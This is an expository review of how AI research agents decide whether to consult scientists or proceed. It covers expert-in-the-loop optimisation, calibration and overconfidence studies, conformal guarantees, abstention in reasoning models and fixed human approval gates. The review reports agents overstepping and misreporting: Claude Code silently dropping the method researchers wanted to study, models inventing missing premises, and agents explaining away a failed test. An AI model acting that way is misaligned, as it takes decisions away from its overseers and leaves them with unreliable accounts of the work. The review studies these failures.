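A large residual shows that every candidate fits badly, but not why. For the drug with limited removal, most of the misfit was in the peak concentration. A pharmacologist might suspect that the body couldn't remove the drug any faster and suggest trying a different dose. The agent could then add the pharmacologist's hypothesis to its library and test it with an experiment.

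When a diffraction pattern has peaks that don't match any of the expected compounds, the agent may be able to find the missing candidate without help. Analysts often do this by searching databases by hand, guided by intuition. *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* (2026) describes software meant to automate this work by proposing compounds and checking them against the pattern. An agent with access to such a tool should normally use it before interrupting anyone.

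Language models can also invent hypotheses. Rowstron and Chadha (*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, 2026) tested an agent called Albert at ARIA, a British research funding agency. Albert explored five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden rules that differed from those on Earth. One part proposed hypotheses, and another chose which to test and when to stop. With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world. But in the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, it found no more than three with either GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, even in the best of three runs. Newer models may well do better. The scoring didn't penalize false rules, so the results don't show how often Albert confidently submitted a wrong explanation.

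Sometimes the instrument is at fault. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) treats stray readings and wrong assumptions about measurement noise as forms of misspecification. A misaligned detector could therefore raise the residual even if the right explanation is already on the list. The agent can check by measuring a reference sample of known composition. But a technician may remember that somebody moved the detector yesterday, so asking could save the agent a long search for a new theory.

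A person can also decide that the question isn't worth any more samples. Rowstron and Chadha also asked Albert to find a good alloy of 40 ingredients, with a penalty for each experiment after the first 15. When the models could write their own code, Gemini 3.1 ran about 159 experiments on average and GPT-5.4 about 35. Gemini 3.1 found better materials, but whether they justified more than four times as many experiments depends on what the materials are for. If nobody has told the agent what an experiment costs or how good the result needs to be, it should ask before it uses up the samples.

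### When to consult an expert during a search

Researchers have studied the choice between measuring and asking most directly in Bayesian optimisation. This method uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose what to try next, with the aim of finding the best recipe or settings in few experiments. The tutorial *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) suggests that an expert could step in at every round, only when the model is very uncertain, or when several options look equally good.

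Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski (2026), in *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization*, treat a question as another kind of measurement. At each step, their program can test a design or ask an expert which of two designs is better. It estimates how much each action would improve its final recommendation, divides this by the action's cost, and takes the action with the highest ratio. (They divide instead of subtracting because the total budget is fixed.)

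On a test problem with six variables, the program asked no questions when an experiment cost half as much as a question. It spent 30% of its budget on questions when an experiment cost five times as much as a question, and 41% when it cost 20 times as much. When an experiment cost five times as much, questions took up 95% of the first quarter of the budget and 4% of the last. Rough comparisons helped narrow the search at first, but the program needed measurements to choose between good designs.

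The experts in these tests were simulated, and their mistakes were random. Haltia and colleagues acknowledge that a real expert may misunderstand the problem, which would make many answers wrong in the same direction. Even random mistakes could mislead the program. It kept asking a moderately unreliable expert and ended up with worse designs than when the expert was so unreliable that the program soon stopped relying on the answers.

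In *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts* (2024), Xu, Adachi and colleagues describe a program that asks an expert to accept or reject a proposed experiment only when it can't confidently predict the answer. They prove that the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero over time, and that even deliberately bad advice can't make the long-run rate of progress worse than it would be without an expert.

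Xu and colleagues tried this with four battery researchers, who took between a few seconds and several minutes to answer, while making and testing a battery cell takes at least a week. The experts' advice sped up the search for two familiar kinds of electrolyte, the material that carries charge inside a battery. On two new kinds, the experiments the experts chose themselves were worse than random ones, and the program learned to rely on its own model. To make the comparison fair, the team collected 50 judgements from each expert in advance and used a model of those judgements during the search, so the experts couldn't change their minds as results came in.

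Whether to ask also depends on the kind of question. A V, Rana and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaborative Bayesian Optimisation*, expect experts to know something about how a system's parts are related, but not which settings are best. Gupta, Shilton and colleagues (2023), in *BO-Muse*, put the expert in charge of the experiments and have the program suggest unfamiliar ones, because experts can keep refining a familiar idea for too long.

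Several of these methods rely on the expert less as data accumulate. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) reduces the expert's influence on a fixed schedule. This makes sense if the program's model can eventually become accurate with enough data. But in the drug tests, the evidence that every model was wrong appeared only after several experiments, when a program on such a schedule might already have stopped using the expert's input. An agent that stops asking which experiment to run next should therefore keep checking how well its best explanation fits the data, and go back to the scientist if the fit gets worse.

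## How well can an agent judge its own chance of being right?

The rules for asking all start from an estimate of the agent's chance of being right, and that estimate is often much too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), some agents predicted a 77% chance of completing a task but succeeded only 22% of the time. Under a rule to ask only when the estimate is below 75%, an agent like that would typically go ahead without asking and fail nearly four times out of five.

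### Where confidence figures come from

Suppose an agent identifies crystals from diffraction patterns and always mistakes one disordered oxide for its ordered relative. Four of the five ways it could estimate its chance of being right would probably fail to reveal this mistake.

The agent could state its confidence as a figure, such as 90%. This works with any language model and takes almost no extra computation. But Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, report that models tend to give high, round figures and may shift them towards what the user seems to want. The agent would probably state the same 90% for the oxide as for crystals it gets right.

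Kaddour and colleagues got the best-calibrated estimates of success by telling agents to look for bugs in the work. Estimates made before the work began tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made while reviewing the finished work, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

Token probabilities are another way to estimate an agent's chance of being right. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next piece of text, or token, so the probabilities of the tokens in an answer show how likely the model was to write that answer. This can be lower than the chance that the answer is right, because wordings with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", split the probability between them. It can also be too high, since a model that has learned the wrong name for the oxide will give that name a high probability.

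The agent could also answer the question ten times and see how often the answers agree. A common version, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and then measures how widely they vary. Disagreement is good evidence that the agent is guessing, but the agent would give the same wrong answer about the oxide all ten times. Repetition also takes a lot of compute, since ten answers at each of 50 steps take 500 generations, and an agent can't repeat a step that deletes a file or uses up a lab sample.

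Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can train a small classifier, called a probe, on those activations to predict whether an answer is right. Probes sometimes detect errors that don't show in the text, and they take little enough compute to run at every step. A probe might catch the oxide mistake if its training examples included similar mistakes labeled as wrong. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether probes trained on factual questions can predict whether an agent is taking the right actions in a long task with tools.

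The fifth source is a check against something outside the model, such as a crystal database, a reference sample or a different instrument. Only this kind of check is likely to expose the oxide mistake, because it brings in information the model lacks. A second language model trained on the same papers wouldn't count, because it could easily make the same mistake.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* that confidence scores with good calibration overall often fail to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. If an agent scores every candidate answer to an easy question at 95% and every candidate answer to a hard one at 60%, it might be able to use the scores to decide which question to send to a scientist, but not to choose among its own answers to either question.

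### Confidence and caution

An agent that rarely asks for help may be overestimating its accuracy, or it may judge the risk fairly well and go ahead anyway. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations. They asked eight language models to predict recorded human choices and ratings: whether a hotel guest kept a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers rated a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. Each model then saw its prediction again and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

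To measure caution, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a hint from a simple statistical model to each question. For example, a hint might be that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The hints gave every model tested the same information about how accurate a prediction was likely to be. The researchers then fitted a line to each model's escalation rates at different levels of accuracy, and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% escalation as the model's implied threshold.

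The thresholds ran from 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Above 100%, according to the fitted line, a model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. If a mistake is four times as bad as asking a question, the best threshold is 75%, and none of the eight models had a threshold within five points of that.

Model size didn't predict the threshold. The larger of two Qwen3.5 models was more cautious than the smaller, with a threshold of 81% against 56%, but GPT-5-mini was far less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano, at 53% against 91%.

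One study measured models' confidence by comparing how often each model escalated with and without a hint about its accuracy. If a model escalated 40% of the time without a hint, and also 40% of the time when the hint gave an accuracy of 80%, its implied estimate of its own accuracy was 80%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while average accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%.

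Averages can hide large errors in both directions. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate was 80%, close to its accuracy of 78%, but its self-estimates were as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on Wikipedia comments.

The method assumes that removing the hint changes only the model's estimate of its own accuracy. That may be wrong, because the subject of a question also seems to affect how cautious a model is. In another set of questions, moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, models escalated between 68% and 100% of the time, and the hint made little difference. None of the questions were scientific, so a laboratory can't use these thresholds for its own agent, but it could run the same kind of test.

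To know what to fix, a laboratory would need to measure both how accurately an agent estimates its chance of being right (its calibration) and how high that estimate must be before the agent goes ahead without asking (its threshold). Suppose two agents each go ahead with an answer that has a 75% chance of being right, when the laboratory wants at least 85%. The first agent estimates its chance at 90% and has the right threshold, so it needs better calibration. The second correctly estimates 75% but has a threshold of 60%, so it needs a higher threshold, which prompts or further training may provide.

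Overconfidence can also offset a threshold that is too high. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, 97%, and one of the highest thresholds. An agent like that might ask about a reasonable number of questions, but if the laboratory corrected only its confidence, it would start asking about almost everything.

### Forecasts during a long task

A research agent needs to forecast its chance of success while it can still change course. Lin and colleagues tested whether agents can do this by having them state, at every step, their confidence in the current action and the probability that the whole task would succeed. They compared these forecasts with the final result and with a baseline that used only the number of steps so far and was fitted to the results of other runs.

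The calibration error comes from sorting the forecasts into ten bins by size and measuring the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each bin. It is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. The AUROC measures how well the forecasts rank successes above failures. Because the steps of one run share an outcome, the estimates of statistical uncertainty come from resampling whole runs instead of single steps.

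The table shows results for HotpotQA, where an agent using Qwen2.5-32B looked up facts to answer 300 questions, and ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent using Qwen3.5-9B had up to 50 steps to complete a chore.

| Estimate of success | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: AUROC | ALFWorld: calibration error | ALFWorld: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.125 | 0.591 | 0.209 | 0.533 |
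| Stated probability, refitted to past results | 0.028 | 0.588 | 0.008 | 0.549 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.084 | 0.630 | 0.193 | 0.732 |
| Number of steps so far | 0.046 | 0.562 | 0.021 | 0.755 |

Refitting the agent's stated probability to past results gave the lowest calibration error on both HotpotQA and ALFWorld, but it hardly changed how the runs were ranked. On HotpotQA, the product of step confidences ranked the runs best. On ALFWorld, the number of steps had an AUROC 0.22 higher than the agent's stated probability, and a better Brier score than the refitted probability.

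Counting steps worked on ALFWorld because failing runs tended to continue until the step limit. The easiest type of chore took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 and succeeded 14% of the time. A long scientific investigation isn't necessarily a failing one, so a laboratory shouldn't expect step counts to work as well. But it should check that an agent's confidence predicts success better than simple measures like these.

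With another model, Llama-3.1-8B, the stated probability of success had an AUROC of 0.293 on ALFWorld, so failed runs usually had higher forecasts than successful ones. Refitting brought the calibration error below 0.001, but only by making the forecast almost constant at about 11%, the success rate averaged over all steps, so the forecast was useless for deciding when to ask.

The stronger model's forecasts were less well calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 72% of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 66% for Qwen2.5-32B, but its calibration error was about twice as large, at 0.248. Its stated probability still ranked runs by their chance of success better than the number of steps did. The best method changed from one set-up to the next, and Lin and colleagues warn against treating these results as a general ranking of methods.

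The agents became more overconfident as a run progressed. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. These errors partly cancel out in an average over the whole run, so a laboratory should check early and late forecasts separately.

Warnings also have to come early. In runs where Qwen3.5-9B made a mistake, the first mistake came about a third of the way through, and the agent's stated confidence at that step averaged 86%. The agent later recovered the lost progress in 60% of these runs, but only 10% of them succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps it had used to recover.

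### Fitting a threshold to past results

If a laboratory has old questions with known answers, it can find out what the agent's confidence is worth. Suppose the agent answers 200 such questions and states one of four confidence levels each time. The last two columns show what happens if it keeps every answer at that level or above and escalates the rest:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Coverage | Selective risk |
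|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60 | 57 | 95% | 30% | 5.0% |
| 95% | 60 | 54 | 90% | 60% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 80% | 10.6% |
| 80% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 100% | 17.5% |

The laboratory can recalibrate the agent by replacing each stated confidence with the share of answers at that level that were correct, so that 90% becomes 80%. If the agent used more confidence levels, with fewer answers at each, these shares would be noisy and might not rise with confidence. Isotonic regression corrects this by fitting the closest set of shares that never falls as confidence rises, and Platt scaling fits a smooth curve. In Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA test, 25 runs with known results were enough to improve the forecasts in about three quarters of trials, and 200 were enough in almost all of them.

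With the 85% threshold given earlier for the cost rule, an agent that relied on its stated confidence of 90% would go ahead, but a recalibrated one would ask.

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk, the error rate among the answers the agent keeps, against coverage, the share of answers it keeps. If the laboratory wants no more than 8% of the kept answers to be wrong, it should set the threshold at a stated confidence of 95%, which gives 60% coverage. However, a target error rate can let in weak answers, because stronger ones lower the overall rate. With a target of 11%, the agent could also keep the answers with a stated confidence of 90%, although a fifth of those are wrong.

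The future error rate could exceed 8% despite the results in the table. With 9 errors in 120 answers, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 13%. The strictest threshold has a similar upper limit because it is based on only 60 answers. The laboratory would need more old questions to be confident that the rate is below 8%, and it should test its chosen threshold on a separate set of questions from those used to choose it.

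If people check only the questions that the agent escalates, they will never find out how often its confident answers are wrong. Checking a random sample of the answers it did not escalate would show them this.

### What a conformal guarantee promises

Conformal prediction provides a guarantee without assuming that the agent's confidence is accurate. In the standard version, the agent returns a list of possible answers, and the list contains the right one at or above the guaranteed rate.

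Suppose the agent gives each candidate compound a probability, and the laboratory wants the right compound on the list 90% of the time. It would do the following:

1. Take 99 old samples whose composition it knows.
2. For each sample, record the probability that the agent gave to the right compound.
3. Sort these 99 probabilities and find the tenth lowest. Say it is 0.12.
4. For each new sample, list every compound that gets a probability of at least 0.12.

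This works because the new sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order. There is a 10% chance that the probability the agent gave to the sample's correct compound is among the ten lowest of the 100, and otherwise the compound is on the list. The method still works if the agent's probabilities are badly calibrated, but the lists will tend to be longer. The agent could then go ahead when the list has one compound, and take more measurements or ask a scientist when it has several.

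The guarantee applies to all samples together, not separately to those where the agent goes ahead. If 60 out of 100 lists have a single compound and all ten misses are among them, 17% of the agent's own identifications will be wrong. The method also can't add a compound that was never a candidate, so it doesn't fix an inadequate hypothesis set.

It also requires the old and new samples to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of arrival was equally likely. Research tends to break this condition by design, because a laboratory calibrates its agent on materials it understands and then sends it to look for materials that nobody has made. In the example with 200 questions, suppose half of the new questions concern an unfamiliar family of materials, and 30% of the agent's confident answers about them are wrong. The selective risk would rise from 7.5% to about 19%, and the increase might not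 show in the agent's confidence.

A change in task format may be enough to make an agent's confidence threshold unreliable. LAB-Bench tests biology research skills such as finding facts in papers and correcting laboratory protocols. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) tests similar skills more realistically, for example by having models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Accuracy was 26 to 46 points lower on the newer tasks, depending on the model and type of task. An agent with a threshold fitted to the older tasks would make far more errors on the newer ones unless its confidence fell by a similar amount.

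An agent also affects which cases it meets next, because each experiment depends on earlier results. Lin and colleagues describe extensions that give more weight to old cases resembling the new ones, or adjust the threshold as errors are found. These can help with gradual changes, but the first works only if some old cases resemble the new ones, and the second needs prompt feedback, which may take months to arrive in research. For a new class of material, the laboratory should probably not rely on the old guarantee until people have checked some of the agent's answers.

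### Declining science questions

LAB-Bench lets people and models decline a question when they have insufficient information, so it measures both coverage and selective risk. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) reports results for a literature search tool built at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. These are averages over four types of task, covering databases, protocols, DNA and protein sequences, and cloning:

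| | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 88% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 with the search tool | 93% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 51% |
| GPT-4o with the search tool | 65% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 40% |

GPT-5.4 declined about as many questions as the experts but made far more errors on the rest. Part of that gap surely comes from differences in knowledge, not self-assessment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model, had a slightly lower error rate than GPT-5.4 because it declined 43% of the questions, but GPT-5.4 got more right in total. We can't tell which model was better at choosing what to decline, because we have only one point on each model's risk-coverage curve. GPT-5.4 might have done much better than 40% if it had also declined 43%.

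The search tool affected the two models differently. GPT-4o declined more questions and made fewer errors on the rest, while GPT-5.4 answered more questions with the same error rate. (The tool's developers ran these tests, and used about 80% of the questions for the results with the tool.)

Another test used 91 questions that could be answered only from the full text of a particular paper. Without any sources, GPT-5.4 had good reason to decline, but it answered all 91 and got 82% wrong. With web search it answered 92% and got 24% of those wrong, and with the EMBL tool it answered 96% and got 17% wrong.

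Predicting the results of experiments is harder, and closer to what a research agent does when it decides what to test. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) collected 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology from papers published after March 2025. They asked 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and human experts to predict the outcomes without searching the web. The models got between 14% and 26% right, and the experts about 20%.

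The experts and the models also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without doing the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time when they gave the lowest rating and about 80% when they gave the highest. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their stated confidence was no more helpful. No threshold on these ratings could make a model's predictions reliable, whereas a laboratory could reasonably act on the experts' top-rated predictions. However, the experts could have given the top rating to at most a quarter of the questions, because their overall accuracy was about 20%.

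The experts' ratings also predicted which questions the models would get right. An agent could therefore ask a scientist "Can anyone predict this without doing the experiment?" instead of asking for a prediction of the result. Scientists might answer that question more reliably, and perhaps more quickly. Newer models may also rate their own predictions better than those in the study.

### Reasoning models and missing information

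Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers typically train them on problems whose answers a computer can check. This training rewards right answers, which could discourage a model from saying that a question has no answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models abstain when they should, using 20 sets of questions, many of them unanswerable. Some of the science and mathematics questions had their background information deleted, leaving only the final question. When they should have abstained, two reasoning models did so 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They also did worse on the mathematics and science questions.

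When one of the models, s1, could write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of 512, its accuracy on answerable questions rose. But it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable questions and less often on another, and it often invented the missing information.

The models' reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. A laboratory could have software search for such doubts and alert a scientist, but this would cause more false alarms. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, their results became less precise, especially for s1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work.

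Later studies reached similar conclusions. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that seven reasoning models tended to do worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, and wrote at least as much reasoning about the unanswerable ones. It also compared the models with versions without reasoning training, and again traced the problem to that training.

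The effect of model size is less clear. Kirichenko and colleagues found that larger models were hardly any better at abstaining, while *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that larger reasoning models tended to do better. The difference may arise because the first result comes mainly from non-reasoning models.

*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) provides evidence that models can often detect a missing premise even when they go on to answer. Li and Gu used a single unanswerable arithmetic problem to train Qwen3 models to imitate how they themselves behave when told to abstain if necessary. After ten small updates, the models abstained more appropriately on seven sets of questions, including graduate-level science. One arithmetic problem can't have taught them which facts a science question needs, so they probably had much of that ability already. Most of the models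 in these studies are small or date from 2024 and 2025, and the largest current models may behave differently.

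## Should people fix the stopping points in advance?

A laboratory can't count on an agent to stop itself if the agent may notice that information is missing and answer anyway. The laboratory can instead set up human gates, points fixed in advance where work can't continue until a person approves it. For example, a scientist might have to approve every research question before the agent touches any data.

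### Two ways to spend a scientist's time

Fixed stopping points work even when the agent detects no problem. For example, a crystallographer who had to approve the A-Lab's targets could have looked for known disordered versions of them before the robots mixed any powder.

Gates can also make scientists approve a method before they see the results, so they can't pick whichever method gives the most exciting answer. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that these scientists must oversee their agents carefully, disclose what the agents did and answer for the research. That is easier for someone who had to approve the main decisions.

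But it is hard to know in advance where an agent will need help. When training proved too slow, Claude Code dropped the planning method that Trehan and Chopra wanted to study. Gates on the research question and the finished paper would not have prevented this, because the change happened between them. Ai2 notes that scientific work rarely follows a fixed plan, because scientists add datasets, change tools and react to unexpected results. An agent that asks when it is unsure can raise problems as they come up, without taking up a scientist's time when the work is going well.

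Suppose an agent produces 100 results, 20 of them wrong. It is unsure about 20 results, and 12 of those are wrong. The other eight errors are among the 80 results it is confident about. A scientist needs 15 minutes to review a result and spots three-quarters of the errors.

| | Results reviewed | Scientist's time | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks when it is unsure | 20 | 5 hours | 9 |
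| A gate on every result | 100 | 25 hours | 15 |

The gate catches six more errors, all among the results the agent was confident about, but takes 20 more hours. That is 3 hours and 20 minutes per extra error, so the gate is worthwhile if an error that gets through would waste more time than that.

### The HLER experiment

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested gates on HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), a system that carries out social science studies and writes them up. Language-model agents propose questions, criticise methods and draft the paper. Work stops at three gates: the choice of research question, the identification strategy (the argument for why a pattern in the data reflects cause and effect), and the decision to publish.

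Zhu and colleagues compared HLER with a version that had no gates. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same prompts for the reasoning steps they shared. Each version ran 25 times on each of four datasets. Three expert reviewers judged, by majority vote, whether the question was feasible, whether the identification strategy was credible, and whether the paper was consistent with its own results. A run failed if the output it put forward had a critical defect in any of these three areas.

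| Dataset | Failures with HLER | Failures without gates |
|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank (health data on about 500,000 people) | 12% | 64% |
| China Health and Nutrition Survey | 16% | 72% |
| China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study | 20% | 64% |
| Population registers from Qing-dynasty China | 16% | 88% |
| All four | 16% | 72% |

Zhu and colleagues expected the biggest improvement on the data least familiar to the model. As a rough measure of familiarity, they searched the medical database PubMed for each dataset's name. The Qing registers fit this expectation, with two results and the largest improvement. The pattern doesn't hold among the other three datasets, where the retirement study had the fewest results (5,175) but the smallest improvement.

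### How much of the improvement came from the gates?

The two versions also differed in how they handled data. HLER prepared the data and estimated effects with fixed code, while the other version let the language model write its own. To separate the two changes, Zhu and colleagues did another 80 runs on the two Chinese surveys, 20 for each combination:

| | Gates | No gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% failed | 35% failed |
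| Code written by the model | 45% failed | 70% failed |

Gates probably help, but fixed code seems to have mattered at least as much. Fixed code reduced the failure rate by 25 percentage points with gates and 35 without, while gates reduced it by 15 points with fixed code and 25 without. The evidence for gates is weaker. With fixed code in place, they reduced failures from seven in 20 runs to four in 20, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time.

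In Zhu and colleagues' runs, gates prevented more failures when the model wrote its own code than when it used fixed code. We would expect this if each safeguard partly makes up for the absence of the other, whereas Zhu and colleagues suggest that the two may reinforce each other. With only 20 runs per combination, the data can't settle this.

It isn't obvious why fixed code helped so much, since data processing was the main fault in only one failed run of each version in the main experiment. Fixed code may have given the writing agent reliable numbers to report. Mismatches between the results and the text were the main fault in 18 runs without gates or fixed code, but in only three HLER runs.

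Some laboratories already divide the work between a language model and fixed software. Ryan Kosai of Potato, a laboratory automation company, told R&D World that its language model proposes ideas and interprets papers, while fixed software calculates volumes and controls liquid transfers. An agent that gets 5% of the volumes wrong can ruin an experiment.

Some checks can replace a gate. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), an earlier paper on the system, compared research questions that the model proposed with and without a summary of the dataset. The summary raised the share of feasible questions from 41% to 87% without anyone having to review them.

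### The papers that were withheld

Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success at containing an error if the person at a gate refused to approve a flawed paper. This is reasonable, because gates are meant to keep bad papers from getting out. But it means many more than 16% of HLER's runs went wrong.

The reviewers found the identification strategy unconvincing in 35% of HLER's runs, the paper inconsistent in 22% and the question infeasible in 17%. At least 35 of the 100 runs therefore had a critical flaw. Only 16 counted as failures, so at least 19 flawed runs must have ended at a gate. HLER produced at most 65 sound papers from 100 runs, compared with 28 for the version without gates.

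We can also estimate the selective risk, which here is the error rate among HLER's approved papers. If the gates stopped exactly 19 runs, 16 of the 81 approved papers had a critical flaw, or about 20%. If they stopped more, the rate was higher. A 20% rate is much lower than 72%, but still too high for the papers to be published without further review.

The scoring also may not have been fully blind. The reviewers weren't told which version had produced each run, but only HLER could have produced a record that ends with a refusal at a gate.

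One of the withheld papers was stopped at a gate. In it, HLER set out to test whether a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents before and after the scheme began. This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, and a standard test showed that they had already been diverging. Early drafts understated the problem and presented a smaller sample as a possible fix. Later reviews gave the problem more weight, and the human researcher in charge refused to approve the paper.

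The agents explained away the evidence they had, so their confidence would have been a poor guide to when to stop. But the test had already failed at the identification stage, and the study apparently continued past the second gate. A simple rule to stop whenever this test fails could have saved the work of drafting and revising the paper.

### Who was at the gate?

It isn't clear how many of the decisions a person made. Zhu and colleagues describe a human researcher at the gates, but they also mention "gate-specific approval agents" that were active only in HLER, so software may have prepared or even made some of the decisions. In Zhu and Wang's earlier experiment, a human researcher chose the question in each of 14 runs.

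If a person decided at every gate in the later experiment, there were up to 420 decisions, three for each of 140 gated runs. Zhu and colleagues didn't record how long these took, what the person looked at, or whether a second person would have agreed. So a laboratory can't learn from the experiment how careful its gatekeepers need to be. Someone taking part in a test of gates may also be more alert than a scientist who has already approved 50 good papers that month.

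### What happens when the agent decides

The best evidence on agents that choose when to ask comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the gap grew as tasks became more complex. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

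This suggests that Claude has some sense of when a task is difficult. It doesn't show that the questions came at the right time, because an agent that asked at random moments during complicated-looking tasks could produce the same pattern. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks.

Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for stopping. The most common were:

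- to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- to ask for missing passwords or access (12%)
- to get approval before acting (11%)

Most of these are blockers, requests for permission or choices that belong to the user. None is doubt about whether the evidence supports a conclusion, though such doubt is probably a more important reason to stop in research than in programming.

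The interruptions may be better evidence of bad timing. In 32% of them, people supplied missing technical context or corrected something. Claude could probably have avoided some of these by asking first, although we can't tell how many from the figures.

Anthropic uses the study to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action. New users let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

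Anthropic sells the agent, so it benefits if people see less need for approvals. Its argument is also weaker for research than for software, which people can often check by running it. Anthropic says the shift may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. The argument also doesn't count against gates like HLER's, where people make three decisions in a whole project. A laboratory could use these gates and still let the agent ask questions in between.

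### Experts disagree, even about clear cases

A person may be wrong whether they review an agent's work at a fixed stopping point or answer a question the agent asks. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten researchers to score AI safety research proposals written by a language model. They then built a benchmark of 92 pairs in which one researcher clearly preferred one proposal, and estimated that other researchers would pick the same proposal 77% of the time. The best language model picked it 60% of the time.

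The 77% measures agreement with one researcher's opinion, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better. It also applies only to clear cases, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale and where the researcher still felt strongly confident after discussing the proposals with a colleague. Before these discussions, researchers comparing proposals on the same topic agreed 53% of the time. A laboratory that put 0.77 into the fallible-adviser rule for every question could therefore badly overrate its experts.

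Discussion seems to have made confidence more informative. Before discussion, even strongly confident researchers agreed with others about as often as chance would predict. Afterwards, strongly confident researchers agreed 68% of the time, although fewer than a fifth of the judgements were strongly confident. For an important decision, it may therefore be worth having two scientists answer separately and then discuss their answers.

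People may add little when an agent can measure its own progress. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents that developed training methods to reduce ten faults in language models, such as deception. The agents could test each method against benchmarks, and giving them ideas from experienced researchers at the start didn't improve their results. So a laboratory should compare its results with and without a fixed stopping point before assuming that it helps.

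### Tired, trusting and slow reviewers

A gate on every result also depends on the scientist staying alert. In the example with 100 results, suppose the scientist reviews all of them but gets tired and spots only half of the errors. They then catch 10 errors in 25 hours. If they review only the 20 results the agent is unsure about and stay alert, they catch nine in five hours.

An agent can easily produce more work than one person can review properly. An HLER run takes 20 to 25 minutes and costs about a dollar in model fees, so an agent working continuously could finish about 21 runs in an eight-hour day. The researchers in the TASTE study had about 18 minutes to assess each set of three proposals, before any discussion. At that pace, a scientist would need more than six hours just to choose the questions for those 21 runs. Participants at a workshop described by Aiken (2026) raised the growing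 burden of review as a practical problem and wondered whether people might skip the thinking altogether.

People may also approve work without checking it because the agent is usually right. If an agent is right 98% of the time, a reviewer sees 49 good results for every bad one, and careless approval nearly always turns out fine. More accurate agents could therefore make gates less effective. A laboratory could check for this by adding a few results with known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches.

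Scientists seem to pay more attention where their expertise matters. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), analysed messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed greater scientific expertise. They may also have checked answers outside the chat, so we can't conclude that they accepted the other answers without checking them.

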